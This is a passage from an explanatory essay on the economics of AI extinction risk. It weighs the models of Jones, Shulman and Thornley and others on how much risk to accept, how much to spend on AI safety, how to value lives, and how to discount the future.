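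Jones then considers a single gamble on AI, with no further risk afterward. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. In the cases with longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
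| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Someone who thinks AI will bring prosperity but not a cure for ageing should therefore accept a far smaller risk than Bostrom's 97%.

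In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk therefore falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% as the discount rate falls. This is because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. The extended version of Bostrom's formula gives much lower thresholds for long futures because it assumes that AI benefits only people already alive.

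Jones leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. The original code sometimes settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. A correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk. Anyone who counts unlived lives, unfinished work or the despair of a last generation has a reason to think the two are different, because those losses arise almost entirely when everyone dies.

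## Weighing the loss against other uses of money

A government or donor that spends $10 billion on AI safety can't spend the same money on hospitals or on protecting children from malaria. Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life. If that price held for larger sums, $10 billion would save two million lives.

### What people pay for a little more safety

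When governments decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air, they use economists' estimates of how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Economists get these estimates by asking people or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, since someone who would pay only $1,000 for that small reduction might give up everything they owned to avoid certain death.

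Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

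1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

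About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgement, which they defend by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence about this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package fails a cost-benefit test if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points, so the margin isn't large.

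AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A donor should demand a larger reduction, because AI work would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4,100 to save as many existing people as $10 billion of bed nets. The thresholds differ because the first values a life at $7 million, based on what Americans will pay for their own safety, while the second uses the $5,000 it costs to save someone in a much poorer country.

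### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks the same question about AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

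In the baseline of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs, the average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, though a third of the simulations gave zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

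In the baseline result, however, the costs are about four times the benefits. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch arises because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with only one year's cost. The last column of the table recalculates some of Jones's results with all ten years of cost included.

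| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, a fifth of it removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| Baseline, also counting one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |

After this correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and about 16% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, but their answers weren't limited to the next ten years.

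The zeros in the table also depend on a pessimistic assumption about the first few billion dollars. If spending a year's GDP removes only half of the removable risk, $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 840,000, far less than the 1 in 65,000 that Shulman and Thornley's test requires. But the cheapest and most useful work usually comes first, and Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. Gilson (2026) quoted Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could well be true, but the model doesn't support the accompanying figure of at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

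Low spending isn't good evidence that people place little value on survival. A lecture on the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) page points out that every country benefits when one makes the world safer, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A government that prevents a catastrophe also has no visible result to show voters.

### Giving weight to unlived lives

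Counting 30 billion unlived lives in full adds 2.2 trillion life-years to the 328 billion that existing people stand to lose. If a government would pay $1 billion for a small cut in extinction risk for the sake of living people alone, it should pay $7.7 billion when it also counts the unlived lives. If each unlived life counts for a tenth as much, it should pay $1.7 billion. If it counts 100 trillion unlived lives in full, it should pay $22 trillion.

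Shulman and Thornley think that sums like the last one make this argument useless to a democratic government. A government that followed it would have to cut pensions, medical care and funding for parks and sport in exchange for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley would rather count future generations through what living citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and later rebuild.

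They expect this policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as a far more expensive one, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later measures have less risk left to remove. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Their argument is about what voters will accept, though, and someone who counts unlived lives in full could still think voters are badly mistaken.

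Bed nets can also add future lives, because a child saved from malaria may have children. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden answer "not in standard population models". If everyone alive contributes equally to later generations, saving 1% of humanity adds as many future people as cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point. AI work then still has to cut the risk by 1 in 4,100 to match the bed nets, however long the future is. But if land or some other limit fixes the size of the population, other people's descendants would have taken the place of the child's. Only extinction then removes the later generations, so counting unlived lives strongly favours preventing it.

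### Putting a dollar price on extinction

Some writers put a dollar value on extinction itself. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the loss at $600 trillion. He valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the world population of roughly six billion to account for people who would never be born.

Parson (2007) writes in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that using more usual values of a life would make Posner's figure 40 to 100 times larger. Posner used the low value only for disasters with a yearly probability below one in a million. For a more likely asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life, which gives a loss of $3 quadrillion. By these values, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as killing everyone. An expected loss already multiplies the harm by its probability, so lowering the value of a life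 because a disaster is unlikely counts the low probability twice.

Another approach is to add up everything people own. In a report on losing control of AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) started with total world wealth of $487 trillion, reasoning that extinction would destroy all of it, and averaged this with Posner's figure to get $543.5 trillion. They used the result to plot a point on a chart that also includes blackouts and thefts. The chart's scale is logarithmic, so a large error would move the point only slightly.

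World wealth is a much worse measure of the loss. It comes to about $59,000 per person, and a child who owns nothing adds nothing to the total. By a literal count, an AI that killed everyone but left the buildings standing might destroy no wealth, although houses and shares are valuable because people can use them. A fire that destroyed every building but killed no one would cause an enormous loss of property, yet it would be much less bad than extinction.

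Raising Posner's value to $10 million a life doesn't produce a true price either. For 8.2 billion people it gives $82 quadrillion, over 700 times the world's annual output. The value of a statistical life is based on how people trade small amounts of money for small changes in risk. A government can use it to help decide how much to spend on lowering a 1% risk to 0.9%. But if everyone died, nobody would be left to receive compensation, and the value of a statistical life can't show what sum would make up for the loss.

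### Discounting lives in the distant future

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). At 1% a year, a life 200 years from now therefore has e^(−2), or about 14%, of the weight of a life today. At 3%, it has e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

Discounting also limits the value of an endless future. If the same number of people are born each year forever, a discount rate of r gives them the same total weight as only 1/r years of undiscounted births, or 100 years at 1%. The table applies this to the assumptions behind Newberry's 100 trillion lives, which imply about 110 million births a year for a million years.

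| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a life 200 years away | Weighted number of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 110 trillion |
| 0.1% | 82% | 110 billion |
| 1% | 14% | 11 billion |
| 3% | 0.25% | 3.7 billion |
| 5% | 0.005% | 2.2 billion |

At a 3% discount rate, all the people of the next million years count for less than half as much as the people alive today. The same rate sharply reduced the value of 1,400 more years of life in Bostrom's model. Whether any of these rates is justified depends on the reason for discounting.

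One reason is *pure time preference*, caring less about something simply because it happens later. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued against this in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). If someone buries broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the wound is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. Distance in time often goes along with things that do matter, such as greater uncertainty or weaker ties to the people affected. But so does distance in space, and nobody proposes to value people 1% less for every mile between us. Parfit and Cowen think we should allow directly for uncertainty, ties and anything else that matters, because none of them changes by a fixed percentage each year.

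In a similar example from the Australian Treasury lecture, discounting at 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today. An individual may reasonably prefer a holiday this year to one next year, but a government that applies the same impatience to other people's lives has to explain why being born later makes someone matter less.

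Growing wealth is a better reason to discount the future, but it applies to money, not to the value of people's lives. If people in 2226 are ten times richer than we are, an extra $100 will help them less than it helps us, so we shouldn't give up much to raise their incomes. But people usually pay more for safety as they get richer, so the dollar value of preventing their deaths would probably be higher.

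The third reason is that those people may never live, because something else may end humanity first. By Ord's estimates, the risk from causes other than AI is about 7.4% a century, so humanity has an 86% chance of surviving them for 200 years. This is equivalent to discounting at about 0.08% a year. If an estimate already includes Thorstad's background risk, discounting it again for survival would count that risk twice.

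Without pure time preference, the case for discounting lives at 1% or 3% is therefore weak. A better argument for giving distant generations less weight is that our ties to them are weaker.

### Whether fear of extinction makes people less patient

The risk of death or extinction also affects how people behave. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person gives next year's wellbeing a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), because either event would stop them from enjoying it. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family where births exactly replace deaths, gives it a weight of 1 − M, because the family would outlast that person's death but not human extinction.

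Both groups therefore become less patient if they come to think extinction is more likely. Someone who raises their estimate of M from zero to 2% a year should give a benefit 30 years away only 55% of its former weight. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger can weaken the incentive to prevent it, because prevention costs money now and its benefits come later.

The model has one exception, for people who believe a measure will lower the risk. They can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. This exception covers most of the spending at issue here. A family that expects a 2% yearly risk has less reason to save for a grandchild's education, but more reason to pay for something that would cut the risk to 1%. The model better explains why frightened people might neglect slow projects, such as training researchers who will do their best work in 20 years. It derives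 these effects from assumptions about how people value the future, so it doesn't show how large they are in practice.

### The claims of people in need now

Someone who gives future lives full weight can still think that people in need today should come first. A child who dies of malaria at three has had almost none of the good things in life, while most of the people who would live in 2200 would probably be richer and healthier than she was. Anyone who thinks we should help the worst off first has a reason to buy bed nets for children like her before spending money to make a long and prosperous future slightly more likely.

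People also have special duties. Parents may feed their own children before strangers, and a country that has plundered another owes it reparations. Thorstad mentions the view that such duties take precedence over improving the far future. This view is plausible because a debtor can't normally refuse to pay on the grounds that the money would do more good elsewhere, and the debt remains even if another trillion future people would benefit.

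These arguments are stronger against spending for the sake of unlived lives than against spending on AI risk. An AI that killed everyone would also kill every child at risk of malaria, and governments have a special duty to keep their citizens alive. The money needn't come from foreign aid or health budgets. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and using the revenue for safety research, so that the people who create the danger pay to reduce it.

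Doubt about what the money achieves is a more serious objection. Donors can count bed nets and compare death rates in villages with and without them, but nobody can observe how much a safety project lowered the chance of extinction. Some safety research may even increase the danger, for instance by making AI systems reliable enough for companies to deploy sooner. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If that means 0.01 percentage points and one year's spending were enough, the cut would save 820,000 existing people on average, at a cost of between about $1,300 and $4.3 million each. AI safety work would be a better use of money than bed nets at the low end of that range and hundreds of times worse at the high end.

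### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Some people answer this doubt by saying that the future is so large that even a tiny effect justifies the spending. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* sets out the calculation before questioning it. If a dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ and the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² expected lives, each dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives, far more than any spending on people alive today could save.

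With stakes this large, whether safety research raises or lowers the risk matters more than by how much. If a dollar of research is slightly more likely to speed up dangerous AI than to make AI safe, the same expected-value calculation implies that donating it does very large expected harm. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule this out for every project.

A more general objection is that always following such calculations can lead someone to accept almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks for your savings and promises to use magic to save 10⁵⁰ lives. Even if you put the chance that this is true at one in 10³⁰, the expected benefit would be 10²⁰ lives. Most people would keep their savings, and would distrust a theory that implied they should hand them over.

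One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But if a million people could each contribute one millionth of what was needed to stop a catastrophe, each would ignore their own contribution and nobody would stop it. Drivers who followed this rule would also stop wearing seat belts, because the chance of a fatal crash on any single trip is below the threshold. Another remedy is to limit how much value the future can have. People who accept a limit can turn the stranger away, but they must also accept that saving another billion happy lives is worth almost nothing when the total is near the limit.

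The risk from AI differs from the stranger's promise because many people who have studied the risk put it at 1% or higher. A single donor has a tiny effect on it, but so does a single voter on an election, and that doesn't make the election unimportant. The case for spending can also be made without counting 10⁵² future lives. If a dollar lowered the risk by 2.17 × 10⁻¹³, saving an existing person would cost about $560, roughly a ninth of the cost with bed nets. If the true effect were a tenth of that, the cost would be $5,600, and bed nets would be slightly better.
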